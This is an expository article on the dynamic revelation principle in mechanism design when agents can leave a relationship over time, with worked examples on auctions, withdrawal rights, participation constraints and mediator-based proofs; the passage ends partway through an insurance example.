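# The dynamic revelation principle when agents can leave over time

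## Mechanisms, truthful reporting and equilibrium

The revelation principle is a theorem of mechanism design, the part of game theory that studies how to choose the rules of an interaction when the participants know things that the rule-maker does not. It shows that if the rule-maker can achieve an outcome in equilibrium under any set of rules, she can also achieve it by asking participants for their private information under rules that make honest answers their best choice. A researcher looking for the best auction or contract therefore only has to consider schemes in which people report what they know and have no reason to lie.

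Economists first proved the revelation principle for interactions that happen once. Many relationships last longer and let people leave, as when a subscriber cancels or a worker resigns. Whether the principle holds in these settings depends on factors that barely arise in the one-period case, such as what a person receives on leaving and what the others infer from the departure. The arguments for several periods all build on the one-period proof, which is short.

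### The parties and the rules

The principal designs the rules, and the agents are the participants. Each agent privately knows something that affects payoffs, such as how much a painting is worth to him. This is his state, which the one-period literature usually calls his type. The principal does not observe it. In the standard model, she and the agents share a prior, which is a probability distribution over the agents' possible states.

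A mechanism consists of a set of messages each agent can send and a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. The outcome is typically an allocation and some payments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) credits the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a communication system with such a rule. Auctions and income taxes are both mechanisms, with bids and tax returns as their messages.

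Fixing the mechanism in advance assumes commitment, which means that the principal announces the mechanism before anyone sends a message and keeps to it even if the messages make her regret it. A buyer can therefore work out beforehand what he will pay if he reveals that his value is high. Without commitment, the seller could raise the price after learning this.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, distinguishes two problems that the principal may face. The first, adverse selection, is getting people to share hidden information honestly. The second, moral hazard, is getting them to take the intended action when others cannot monitor them. A car insurer faces adverse selection because drivers know how reckless they are, and moral hazard because it cannot watch how carefully they drive once they are insured. Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *A Dynamic Adverse Selection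 Multiagent Model with Off-Menu Actions*, define the terms more narrowly. They use "adverse selection" only when the states are private and everyone can see the actions, and "moral hazard" only when the actions are private and everyone can see the states.

### Equilibrium and the proof

An agent's strategy specifies a message for each state he might be in. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent can gain by changing his own while the others keep theirs. When states are private, each agent knows only his own state and compares messages by their expected payoff, given how likely the others' possible states are. Economists call an equilibrium of this kind a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

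In a direct mechanism, agents can only report states, and they may report false ones. The mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. The revelation principle is the claim that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism whose honest equilibrium produces the same outcomes.

To prove it, take a mechanism with outcome rule g and an equilibrium in which agent i sends the message sᵢ(θᵢ) when his state is θᵢ. Now build a direct mechanism. Each agent reports a state, true or false. The new rules look up the message that this agent's old strategy prescribes for the reported state, do the same for everyone else, and apply the old outcome rule to the result:

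g\*(θ₁, …, θₙ) = g(s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ)).

If all agents report truthfully, g receives the same messages as in the original equilibrium, so the outcome is the same for every combination of states.

It remains to show that truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Suppose that agent i, in state θᵢ, could gain by reporting some other state θᵢ′ while the others report truthfully. The rules would then combine the others' equilibrium messages with sᵢ(θᵢ′). But agent i could have produced the same combination in the old mechanism by sending sᵢ(θᵢ′) himself, so he would have had a profitable deviation there. This contradicts the assumption that the old strategies were an equilibrium.

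In symbols, the old equilibrium guarantees that

E[uᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(g(mᵢ, s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θ) | θᵢ]

for every message mᵢ that agent i could send, where uᵢ is his payoff and the subscript −i stands for everybody else. Honesty in the direct mechanism requires the inequality only for messages of the form sᵢ(θᵢ′), those that some state of agent i would actually send. The direct mechanism gives him fewer ways to deviate, never more.

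The same device handles hidden actions. In Myerson's sketch, a trustworthy mediator receives everyone's information in confidence. The mediator works out what reports, honest or not, the agents would have sent in the original mechanism, what instructions they would have received, and what they would then have done, whether or not they obeyed. The mediator privately recommends that last action to each agent. An agent gains nothing by disobeying, because the recommendation follows the plan that was already best for him. Incentive compatibility now requires that agents be willing to follow recommendations as well as report honestly.

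Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, gave the earliest version of the revelation principle while proving that no significant voting system free of chance can rule out strategic voting. His version applies to dominant strategies, which are best for an agent whatever the others do. Several economists, including Myerson (1979), independently extended the principle to Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Myerson (1982) then covered one-shot games with both adverse selection and moral hazard. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, regard this as the most general formulation of that early work.

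### A first-price auction

In *Mechanism Design w/ Money*, Shah applies the principle to a sealed-bid auction with two bidders, whose values for the item are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The higher bidder wins and pays their bid. Bidding one's full value is pointless because winning would then bring no profit.

Suppose the rival bids half his value. A bid of b, for b up to one half, wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. A bidder with value v therefore expects a payoff of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is thus the best reply to a rival who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both to do so.

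In the direct version, each bidder reports a value and the mechanism bids half of it for him. A bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r and pays r/2 if he wins, so his expected payoff is r(v − r/2), which is largest at r = v. A bidder with value 0.8 expects 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 if he reports truthfully, but only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if he shades his report to 0.6. Reporting 0.6 is the same as bidding 0.3 in the original auction, where bidding 0.4 was already better. The same bidder wins at the same price in both auctions, so the seller's expected revenue is one third in both.

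The halving rule is right only for this prior and this equilibrium. If the values followed another distribution, the rule would have to use a different fraction, so the designer of the direct mechanism needs to know how the agents would have played. Dominant strategies remove that dependence. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) works through an auction in which the winner pays twice the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best to bid half his value whatever the others bid, and the direct version is the ordinary second-price auction, in which truthful reporting is best whatever the others report.

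The principle reproduces one chosen equilibrium of the old mechanism, but the direct mechanism may have others that the principal would dislike. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example with two agents, each of whom wants to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies. The direct mechanism then has one equilibrium in which both are honest and another in which both lie. Adding a message that nobody sends in equilibrium can make lying unattractive whatever the other agent does, which leaves honesty as the only equilibrium. The construction in the proof discards such unused messages. Whitmeyer concludes that the principle holds in every environment only for a principal who assumes that the agents will play her favourite equilibrium. Most applied work makes that assumption, often without saying so.

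### Taking part

So far the agents have had no choice about joining. An agent's outside option is what he gets if he stays away, and a participation constraint requires that joining be worth at least that much to him. In one period, the proof still works with this constraint. The direct mechanism gives an agent in each state the same expected payoff as the original equilibrium, so anyone who was willing to join the original mechanism will also join the direct one.

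Myerson's example of a single sale shows that the constraint limits what the principal can achieve. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each party knows only his or her own value. Trade benefits both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. Either party can refuse, and then gains nothing.

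A natural plan is to ask for both values and set the price halfway between them. It fails, because a seller with value $0 expects a profit of 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming $80. Myerson therefore considers a family of plans that treat the two sides alike. Call a trader eager if he or she can profit at most prices (the $0 seller, the $100 buyer) and reluctant otherwise. Two eager traders always trade, at $50. An eager trader and a reluctant one trade with probability q, at a price that leaves the eager one a profit of y. Two conditions then matter:

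- An eager trader must not gain by posing as reluctant, which works out as q(50 − y) ≤ 25.
- A reluctant trader must be willing to take part. The $20 buyer would pay a price of y, so y can be at most 20.

Subject to both conditions, trade is highest when y = 20 and q = 5/6. At these values, there is a one in twelve chance that the two people could both gain from trading but do not trade.

Within this family of plans, beneficial trades are lost only because people can refuse to take part. With y = 25, the honesty condition would allow q = 1, every beneficial trade would go through, and nobody would gain from lying. But the reluctant buyer would have to pay $25 for something worth $20 to her, so she would refuse.

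### When moves follow one another

Nash equilibrium works well enough when all players move at once, but it is too permissive when they move in sequence. It lets a player plan a response that would be against their own interest to carry out, provided the plan prevents the situation that calls for it. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, shows this with a two-move game. An entrant decides whether to enter a market, and if it enters, the incumbent either fights or colludes. The entrant gains from entry only if the incumbent colludes. The entrant is strong or weak with equal probability, and the incumbent cannot tell which. Colluding earns the incumbent 50, while fighting earns it 0 against a strong entrant and 1 against a weak one.

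Suppose the entrant always stays out and the incumbent plans to fight any entry. This is a Nash equilibrium because staying out is the entrant's best reply to that plan, and the plan doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff when nobody enters. But the threat is not credible, because an incumbent that faced entry would give up 50 to get at most 1 by fighting.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, or PBE, removes equilibria of this sort. A PBE specifies the players' strategies and also what each player believes about the others' private information at every point where he might have to move. Battigalli (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, requires that beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies, and that the players' choices from every point onward form an equilibrium given those beliefs. Fighting is not worthwhile for the incumbent whatever he believes about the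 entrant's strength, so in a PBE of this game the entrant enters and the incumbent colludes.

A situation is on path if it has positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium, and off path if it has probability zero. Bayes' rule cannot determine beliefs after an off-path event because it would require dividing by zero, so the basic definition of equilibrium allows any belief there.

That freedom can decide the outcome. Consider a version of the game in which fighting a weak entrant earns 60. If the incumbent thinks a firm that enters is equally likely to be strong or weak, fighting is worth 30 on average and it colludes. If it thinks such a firm is strong with probability only 0.1, fighting is worth 54 and it fights. The entrant then stays out, so entry is off path and the definition of PBE allows the belief. Rasmusen calls this PBE implausible, since there is no reason to expect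 weak firms to enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. Off-path beliefs can matter in the same way in mechanisms where every agent is supposed to stay to the end, because any departure is then off path.

Over several periods, agents learn new information that they can report or conceal, and they can choose to leave in each period. An agent can then plan to report falsely today and leave tomorrow, a combination that does not arise in the proof above. That proof also relied on the new rules being able to send any message in the agent's place, but only the agent can decide to leave. The principal can only recommend that he leave and set the terms so that he wants to.

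## How the choice to leave enters the game

Since only the agent can decide to leave, a model with exit has to specify when he can leave, whether he can come back, what he receives if he leaves, and who finds out. Models differ on these points, and the differences affect how much the principal has to offer to keep him and therefore what she can achieve.

### The terms of leaving

Within a period, an agent may be able to leave before or after he gives the principal information. In Zhang and Zhu's model, the agent learns his current state, decides whether to stay, and then, if he stays, picks an action from a menu. Picking an action has the same effect as reporting a state and receiving an allocation, so an agent who leaves has reported nothing that period. The principal has to base the agent's exit payment on the public record of earlier periods, so the payment doesn't vary with his current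 state.

The timing is different in online shopping. *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2015) studies the right to withdraw that European Union law gives consumers who buy at a distance. The consumer chooses a contract when he orders, and his choice can reveal how much he expects to like the good. After trying the good, he knows more and decides whether to send it back.

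Exit can be permanent or temporary. Zhang and Zhu let each agent leave only once. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025), an agent who rejects the mechanism once gets his outside option from then on, whatever his later states. He therefore weighs the mechanism as a whole, and his participation constraint averages over his good and bad states. If he could instead sit out single periods without affecting later terms, he would skip the bad ones, so the principal would have to make every period worthwhile for him.

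An agent who leaves gets his outside option and may also receive or owe an exit payment. In Krähmer and Strausz's model, a consumer who withdraws gets all his money back, which undoes the contract. In Zhang and Zhu's model, the principal chooses the exit payment, which can be compensation or a penalty. The law often limits penalties. Krähmer and Strausz cite California's ban on demanding cash bonds from employees, and American and German rules against excessive contractual penalties.

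Finally, the other agents and outsiders may or may not see who has left. Zhang and Zhu assume that the principal announces all departures at the end of each period, so the remaining agents know who is still there but have to predict who will leave next. If departures were secret, they would also need beliefs about who remains. Krähmer and Strausz note that if other employers see a young professional resign and take it as a bad sign, his outside option is worse than it was before he took the job.

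### Planning a later departure

An agent who can leave in any period can also plan to leave later. Let zₖ be his payoff in period k if he stays, and φₖ the exit payment if he leaves at the start of period k. In period t, a plan to stay through period L and then leave is worth

Gₜ(L) = E[zₜ + … + z_L + φ_{L+1}],

where there is no exit payment after the final period T. A far-sighted agent compares φₜ, the payment for leaving now, with the largest of these values. Zhang and Zhu describe most earlier work on participation as myopic. In that work, the agent decides in every period whether to stay, but he assumes each time that he will then stay to the end. He compares φₜ only with Gₜ(T).

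Suppose a subscriber with two months left on his contract expects a gain of 3 this month and a loss of 5 next month, and he can cancel for free. A myopic subscriber expects −2 in total and cancels now. A far-sighted one collects this month's gain and cancels before the next month begins.

The two kinds of agent behave alike if, in every later period and state, staying until T is worth at least as much as the exit payment. An agent then gains nothing by leaving later, so no plan beats staying until T. The difference between the two kinds matters when the principal wants some agents to leave. Zhang and Zhu give the example of a streaming firm that would rather lose subscribers whose use costs more than they pay. The difference also matters for an agent who has lied, because terms that persuade honest agents to stay may not persuade him.

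### Participation constraints from weak to strong

Zhang and Zhu sort the literature's participation constraints by when they apply and which payoffs they count. With the outside option set at zero and no exit payment, the main ones are these:

| Constraint | When it must hold | What must be at least zero |
|---|---|---|
| Initial interim | Once, after the agent learns his first state | His expected payoff from the whole mechanism |
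| Periodic interim | In every period, after he learns his current state | His expected payoff from that period on |
| Periodic ex post | In every period, for every combination of the agents' current states | His expected payoff from that period on |
| One-shot ex post | Once, at the end | His realised total payoff |
| Limited liability | In every period | His realised payoff in that period alone |

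Limited liability is the strongest constraint in the table. It rules out a loss in any single period, and therefore over any sum of periods, so all the other constraints hold. The periodic ex post constraint implies the periodic interim one, because a payoff that is never negative, whatever the other agents' states, cannot be negative on average. With only one agent, the two constraints are the same. The periodic interim constraint includes the first period, so it implies the initial interim constraint, which is the weakest.

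The one-shot ex post constraint also implies the initial one, but it neither implies nor is implied by the periodic constraints. The periodic constraints cover only future payoffs, while the one-shot constraint also includes what the agent has already paid or received. Someone who paid 5 in advance for a good that turns out to be worth 2 would still stay to collect it, so the periodic constraints hold. But he has lost 3 overall, which violates the one-shot constraint. Someone who receives 5 today and owes 3 tomorrow gains 2 overall, so the one-shot constraint holds, but he would leave before paying if he could, which violates the periodic constraints.

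Which participation constraint applies depends on whether an agent who leaves gets back what he has paid. If he forfeits it, only his future payoffs matter. If he gets everything back, he can avoid any overall loss, so the principal has to satisfy a constraint on the agent's total payoff.

### A buyer who learns his value later

A small example shows how much money can depend on this. A seller offers a good today for delivery next period. The buyer is type H or type L with equal probability, and only he knows which. Next period he privately learns whether the good is worth 10 or 2 to him. The probability of 10 is 3/4 for H and 1/4 for L, so the good is worth 8 on average to H and 4 to L. Production costs nothing, and the buyer's outside option is worth zero. When he is indifferent, he does what the seller prefers.

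If the seller knew the buyer's type, she could charge him his average value in advance and earn 6 on average. If she instead sets a single nonrefundable advance price, she can earn at most 4 on average. Both types buy at a price of 4, and only H buys at a price of 8, so she earns 4 on average either way. Any other price either loses customers or charges the same customers less.

The seller does better by offering two contracts, and the buyer's choice between them serves as a report of his type. He can pay 8 with no refund, or pay 10 with the right to return the good for a full refund.

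- Type H expects 8 − 8 = 0 from the contract without a refund. The refundable contract also gives him zero, since he either keeps a good worth 10 for which he paid 10, or gets his money back. He is willing to choose the contract without a refund and pay 8.
- Type L would expect to lose 4 on the contract without a refund, so he takes the refundable one. He keeps the good with probability 1/4, and the seller earns 2.5 from him on average.

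Expected revenue is (8 + 2.5)/2 = 5.25. This is still less than 6 because L returns the good when it is worth 2 to him, even though it costs nothing to make.

Letting L keep the good more often would reduce the seller's expected revenue. Suppose L gets the good with probability x when it is worth 2. This adds 1.5x to his average value, which the seller can collect. But a buyer with value 10 could then claim that his value is 2, so his payoff under L's contract must exceed that of a buyer with value 2 by at least 8x. H's probability of having value 10 exceeds L's by one half, so H could gain at least 4x by choosing L's contract. The seller would have to leave him that much, and since the types are equally likely, she would lose 1.25x on balance. The maximum revenue with only the initial interim constraint is therefore 5.25.

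The menu also satisfies the periodic interim constraint, because once H has paid his 8, he wants to collect the good even if it is worth only 2, although in that case he loses 6 overall.

Now suppose the buyer can withdraw without loss after he learns his value. If the seller kept her menu, both types would choose the fee of 8, keep the good when it was worth 10 and reclaim their money otherwise, so she would earn only 4 on average. If she instead charged 10 with a full refund, she would earn 10 with probability one half, or 5 on average.

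The seller cannot earn more than 5 in expectation, even if she knows the buyer's type. Suppose she sells to a buyer with value 2 with probability x. She can charge him at most 2x, and she must leave a buyer with value 10 a surplus of at least 8x so that he reports his value truthfully. If the buyer is type H, she gains at most 0.5x in expectation from the low value and loses at least 6x on the high one. If he is type L, she gains at most 1.5x and loses at least 2x. She should therefore sell to either type only when the good is worth 10 to him.

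The withdrawal right costs the seller 0.25 and leaves the buyer's expected payoff at zero. The loss comes from the one case in eight in which H returns a good worth 2 that H would have kept without the right.

### What later exit rights cost

Krähmer and Strausz prove a more general version of this result, with any number of buyer types and a continuous range of values. They describe a contract by an up-front fee F and a price R at which the buyer can then buy the good. The contract for H above has F = 8 and R = 0, and the one for L amounts to F = 0 and R = 10. Without withdrawal rights, and under standard assumptions about the distributions, the seller's best menu pairs higher fees with lower prices, and more optimistic buyers choose the higher fees.

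A right to withdraw rules out positive fees, because a buyer whose value equals the price R gains nothing by taking the good and would withdraw to recover any fee. The seller could still offer several contracts with a zero fee or a bonus for signing, but she does at least as well by keeping only the contract with the lowest price that covers her costs and dropping its bonus. Buyers then trade more often, which raises the total gains from trade. No buyer is better off, because he could already have chosen that contract with its bonus. The seller gets the total gains minus the buyer's share, so her profit does not fall. Her best option is therefore a single posted price, as it would be if the buyer had inspected the good in a shop before buying.

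That proof covers contracts without lotteries, and Krähmer and Strausz need further conditions on the distributions to extend it. The result does not always hold. *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints* (Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub, 2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a posted price to be optimal; when they fail, the seller offers a menu of quantities. *Supplement to “Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint”* (Heumann, 2020) constructs a two-period learning process under which the principal earns more than from the best static mechanism.

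If the seller can keep a small deposit B when the buyer withdraws, the posted price remains optimal and she adds B as a fee, provided B does not exceed what the least optimistic type expects to gain at that price. With a large enough deposit, the withdrawal right has no effect. In the buyer example, a deposit of 6 is enough to make the menu work again, because H can lose at most 6 under the menu.

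A mandatory withdrawal right can never benefit the seller in this model, since she could have offered it voluntarily, but it can help or harm buyers. In a numerical case with two buyer types, Krähmer and Strausz find that the right lowers total surplus when the types have nearly the same distribution of values and raises it when one type is almost certain to value the good highly.

A seller of several goods can protect the buyer from losses and still gain from linking the periods. *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah, 2016) studies a seller who offers one item per period under limited liability. In an example taken from earlier work, the first item's value exceeds x with probability 1/x, up to a maximum of n, and the second item's value follows the same rule up to eⁿ. Any price from 1 to an item's maximum value brings an expected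 revenue of 1, so selling the two items separately brings 2.

Suppose instead that the buyer names his own price b for the first item, and the seller promises him the second item for free with probability b/(n + 1). The second item is worth n + 1 on average, so the promise is worth b. A buyer who values the first item at v expects v − b + b = v whatever he bids, so he has no reason to bid less than v. If he bids v, he breaks even in the first period and cannot lose in the second. The seller earns the first item's average value, which is 1 + ln n.

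For n = 10 this comes to 3.3, compared with 2 from separate sales, and the ratio grows without limit as n rises. But the guarantee still costs the seller a lot of revenue. If she had to satisfy only the initial interim constraint, she could sell the second item in advance for its average value of 11 and earn 12 in total.

The optimal mechanism under limited liability generally has to balance revenue now against better terms for the seller later. Ashlagi and colleagues show that the seller can secure at least half the optimal revenue by randomising between two simpler mechanisms. One sets the best price for each period separately, and the other allocates each item with a probability that depends only on earlier reports. In the later *Sequential Mechanisms with Ex Post Individual Rationality*, Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah (2023) show that static mechanisms are suboptimal when the buyer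 learns the values of the less valuable products first.

A limit on losses in each period also changes procurement. Belloni, Chen and Sun, in *Computation of Optimal Dynamic Mechanism with Participation Requirements*, study a supplier with a production cost that only he knows and that varies independently from period to period. Without such a limit, he could buy out the principal with a lump sum at the start. In their model, the principal must cover his production costs in every period, which rules out the lump sum. With this requirement, repeating a static contract is no longer optimal, and the amount the principal buys depends on how much future profit she has already promised him.

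These results concern a principal who wants revenue or profit, but exit rights can also prevent an efficient outcome. *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision*, by Caro Burnett and Carrasco, shows this for two partners who choose a joint action in every period. Each partner privately learns which action he prefers, and they cannot pay each other. It is efficient to give more weight to the partner with the more extreme preference, but this tempts both to exaggerate. A mechanism can discourage exaggeration by making a partner who gets more influence today accept less influence in the future.

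If the partners cannot leave, or choose only at the outset whether to join, such mechanisms come arbitrarily close to efficiency when the partners are patient enough. If each partner can instead leave in any period for a fixed lifetime payoff, the mechanism cannot reduce his future influence below the point at which he would leave. This limits how much influence the partners can trade over time. Caro Burnett and Carrasco assume that each partner would strictly prefer leaving to letting the other decide everything. They prove that total payoffs then stay below the efficient level by at least some fixed amount, however patient the partners are.

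Exit rights also affect who ends up in control. Under the best mechanism with forced participation, one partner eventually makes every decision. If both can leave, influence keeps passing between them, but if only one can leave, that partner eventually makes every decision.

### Joining late

An agent may also be free to choose when to join. Models of dynamic selling usually assume that the seller knows when a buyer arrives and can make him a single offer that he must accept at once or lose forever. *Progressive participation* (Bergemann and Strack, 2022) drops both assumptions. The seller does not observe when the buyer arrives, and the buyer can sign up whenever he likes. The buyer wants a good or service continuously, and his value for it changes randomly over time.

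With no production costs and unobserved arrivals, a posted price is optimal for the seller among stationary mechanisms, meaning those whose terms do not depend on the buyer's arrival date. The buyer can purchase at that price at any time, and he prefers to wait if his value is only slightly above it, because his value may still fall. A posted price is also optimal when the seller observes arrivals, but her offer is then "buy now or never", and the buyer accepts if his value is at least the price.

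The buyer waits until his value reaches β/(β − 1) times the price. The number β is greater than 1 and measures what he loses by waiting relative to what he might learn. It is higher when he is impatient or likely to leave the market soon, and lower when his value is volatile.

Suppose initial values are uniform on [0, 1] and β = 2. With observed arrivals, the seller charges 1/2 per unit of time and buyers with values of at least 1/2 sign up immediately. With unobserved arrivals, she lowers the price to 3/8, but buyers wait until their value reaches 3/4. Bergemann and Strack's revenue formula implies that she earns a quarter less. Buyers who start below 3/4 sign up later if their value reaches 3/4 while they are still in the market, whereas under "buy now or never" those who start below 1/2 never buy.

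Bergemann and Strack can still use the revelation principle, because the seller can reproduce any delay inside a direct mechanism. She controls delivery, so she can have the buyer report his arrival immediately and withhold the good at least until he would have signed up. A departure can be harder to reproduce, since the agent may get something by leaving that the principal cannot give him while he stays.

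## The mediator argument for games of several periods

A principal who cannot make an agent leave can still advise him to. In the multi-period model of Forges (1986) and Myerson (1986), a mediator advises agents on every action they control, including whether to leave. With this model, the one-period proof also works for longer relationships.

### The model

Sugaya and Wolitzky set out the model in its current form. There are several agents, a mediator and a finite number of periods, and each period has four steps:

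1. Each agent privately receives a signal. Its probabilities can depend on all earlier signals and actions.
2. Each agent privately sends the mediator a report.
3. The mediator privately sends each agent a message.
4. Each agent takes an action.

A signal is whatever the agent learns in that period, such as his current state or something about what the others have done. Payoffs depend only on signals and actions, so reports and messages affect payoffs only by changing what somebody does.

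The agents talk only to the mediator. Townsend (1988), in *Information constrained insurance*, summarises Myerson's argument that agents can do through a mediator anything they could do by talking among themselves.

The principal writes the mediator's rule in advance. The mediator has no stake in the outcome, so it can follow any rule exactly. It can also take actions of its own, such as delivering a good or charging a fee.

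The signals, actions and payoffs make up the base game, and the sets of possible reports and messages make up the communication system. An outcome is a probability distribution over sequences of signals and actions. The designer takes the base game as given and asks which outcomes can arise in equilibrium under some communication system.

Leaving is one of the actions in the base game, and once an agent leaves, his later actions affect no one. In the four steps, he reports before he decides whether to stay, but in Zhang and Zhu's model he decides first. To fit that timing, one can split each period into two and make staying or leaving the only choice in the first half. If the original rules give him no chance to speak before that choice, the communication system in those rules has only one possible report at that point.

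### Direct communication

In the direct communication system, agent i reports in period t the action he took in period t − 1 and the signal he has just received. The mediator's message to him is a recommended action for period t. An agent is honest if both parts of his report are true, and obedient if he takes the recommended action.

The agent has to report his last action because the mediator may not have seen it. If a worker secretly shirked last month, his best action this month may be different than if he had worked. When everyone can see who has left, the mediator already knows whether the agent stayed, so the signal is the only new information in the agent's report.

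### Forges's proof

Forges proved that any outcome that arises in a Nash equilibrium of a communication system also arises in a Nash equilibrium of the direct system in which all agents are honest and obedient. Sugaya and Wolitzky call her proof convincing but informal, and they give a formal proof based on the same idea.

For any equilibrium of any communication system, we can give each agent a personal mediator. The agent tells it his signal and his last action, and it sends the central mediator the report that his equilibrium strategy prescribes. When the central mediator replies, the personal mediator tells the agent which action the strategy prescribes next. The agent has no reason to lie to his personal mediator, because he could reprogram it at any time if he wanted it to send a different report.

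A single mediator now replaces the personal mediators and the central one. It runs the personal programs, which are fixed at the old equilibrium strategies so that the agents can no longer change them. In each period, it works like the mediator in Myerson's one-period sketch. It takes each agent's report as true and computes the fictitious report he would have sent under his old strategy and the fictitious reply he would have received. It then recommends the action he would have taken next.

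The mediator records the fictitious reports and replies, because an agent's old strategy may have depended on earlier ones. The agent sees only the recommendation. If the old strategies involved chance, the mediator randomises with the same probabilities.

If everyone is honest and obedient, the fictitious reports and replies that the mediator chooses in period 1 have the same probabilities as in the old equilibrium, and so do the actions. Period 2 then starts from the same distribution of histories. The same argument applies to each later period, so the outcome is the same as in the old equilibrium.

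It remains to show that no agent can gain by deviating. Let d be any plan of false reports and disobedience in the direct system. An agent could have achieved the same result in the old system by imitating the merged mediator in his head. He would decide what d has him claim, and send the report that his old strategy prescribes for someone in that situation. When the real reply arrived, he would work out which action the merged mediator would have recommended, and then do what d prescribes after that recommendation. Call this strategy s(d), and let s\* be his old equilibrium strategy. If U is his expected payoff in the old system and V his expected payoff in the direct one, then

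V(d) = U(s(d)) ≤ U(s\*) = V(honesty and obedience).

The inequality holds because s\* was a best reply to the others' strategies.

This argument covers exit even though the mediator cannot leave on anyone's behalf. Suppose d is the plan to report a false state today and leave tomorrow. Its counterpart in the old system is to send today the message that goes with the false state and leave tomorrow. The agent could do that under the old rules, so it must have been unprofitable in the old equilibrium.

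In the old system, the agent also had deviations that he no longer has. He could send messages that his strategy never prescribed, and he saw the central mediator's replies, which could tell him more than the recommendation does.

Myerson noted in 1986 that the same reasoning applies to mechanisms in which agents lie in equilibrium. A designer can replace such a mechanism with one in which agents are honest and the mediator gives them the advice they would have received by lying. These arguments concern Nash equilibrium, and stronger equilibrium concepts raise further problems.

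With a single agent, the construction amounts to taking an average. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Hidden Income and Hidden Actions* (Doepke and Townsend, 2002) studies an agent who privately learns his income in each period, receives or pays a transfer, and then secretly decides how much to invest, which affects his income in the next period. In the paper's general mechanism, he sends one message before the transfer and another after it, and the planner then replies.

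In the direct mechanism, the agent reports his income once each period, and the planner responds with a transfer and a recommended investment. For each reported income and record of earlier periods, the planner chooses these with the same probabilities as in the equilibrium of the original mechanism, averaged over the messages they might have exchanged. An agent who misreports his income gets what he would have got in the original mechanism by acting as if the false income were true. The planner in this model has to offer the agent his reservation utility only at the outset, so the proof does not cover later departures.

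### The buyer's contracts in direct form

The example of the buyer from the previous section shows how the conversion works when the agent can leave. The good is worth 10 to him with probability 3/4 if he is type H and 1/4 if he is type L, and otherwise it is worth 2. Suppose the seller offers two contracts. The buyer can pay 6 with no refund, or pay 7 with the right to return the good for a refund of 6. This menu brings the seller 4.25 on average, less than the 5.25 from the best menu, but the theorem does not require the menu to be optimal.

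In equilibrium, H pays 6 and always keeps the good. L pays 7, keeps the good if it is worth 10 and returns it if it is worth 2. The direct mechanism asks for the buyer's type today and his value next period, and then carries out this strategy for him as far as it can:

| Reported type | Reported value | Fee | Advice | Refund if he leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10 | 6 | Stay | 0 |
| H | 2 | 6 | Stay | 0 |
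| L | 10 | 7 | Stay | 6 |
| L | 2 | 7 | Leave | 6 |

To check that honesty and obedience are optimal, start with the second period, when the buyer has already paid the fee.

- If he reported H, staying gives him a good worth 10 or 2 and leaving gives him nothing. He should stay, as the mediator advises.
- If he reported L, leaving gives him 6. He should stay if the good is worth 10 and leave if it is worth 2, which is again the advice he gets after an honest report.

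The refund does not depend on the value he reports. Reporting a false value would only get him worse advice, so he has no reason to lie.

In the first period, he chooses which type to report:

- An honest H expects 8 − 6 = 2. If he claims to be L, he pays 7 and then either keeps a good worth 10 or takes the refund of 6, so he expects ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 6 − 7 = 2. He gains nothing by lying.
- An honest L expects ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6 − 7 = 0, which is also what he gets if he does not buy. If he claims to be H, he expects 4 − 6 = −2.

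Honesty and obedience are therefore optimal throughout. Lying gives H as much as telling the truth only because he can leave afterward. If he claimed to be L and then always kept the good, his expected payoff would be only 8 − 7 = 1.

In this example, the buyer learns nothing from the mediator's advice and could decide for himself whether to return the good. Advice matters more when the mediator knows something the agent does not, usually because another agent has reported it.

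### Why the mediator keeps reports confidential

Suppose an agent gets 3 from staying in a good case, −1 from staying in a bad case, and 0 from leaving, and the two cases are equally likely. The mediator knows which case it is, and the principal wants the agent to stay in both. If the agent also knows, he leaves in the bad case. If he doesn't know, he stays, because he expects ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1 from staying. If the principal published what the mediator knows, the agent would leave half the time. The agent would be better off, expecting 1.5 instead of 1.

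If following the advice is best for an agent whatever extra information he might receive, it is also best when he does not receive it, because he then has to be willing to stay only on average across the possible cases, rather than in each one. Withholding the information therefore never makes obedience harder to achieve, so the direct mechanism tells each agent only what to do.

The advice may still need to carry some information. Suppose that staying in the bad case is worth −5. An agent with no information expects −1 from staying, so he always leaves. The mediator can do better by advising him to stay whenever the case is good, and with probability 3/5 when it is bad. When he hears "stay", the probability of the good case is 5/8, so he expects exactly zero from staying and is willing to follow the advice. He then stays 80% of the time, compared with 50% if he knew the case.

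Confidentiality can also make agents more willing to report honestly. Townsend computed an example in which agents a and b share 10 units of consumption in each of two periods. Agent a privately learns in period 1 whether his need for consumption is low or high, and b learns the same about his own need in period 2. They can insure each other by giving more to whoever reports a high need, but this tempts both to exaggerate their needs.

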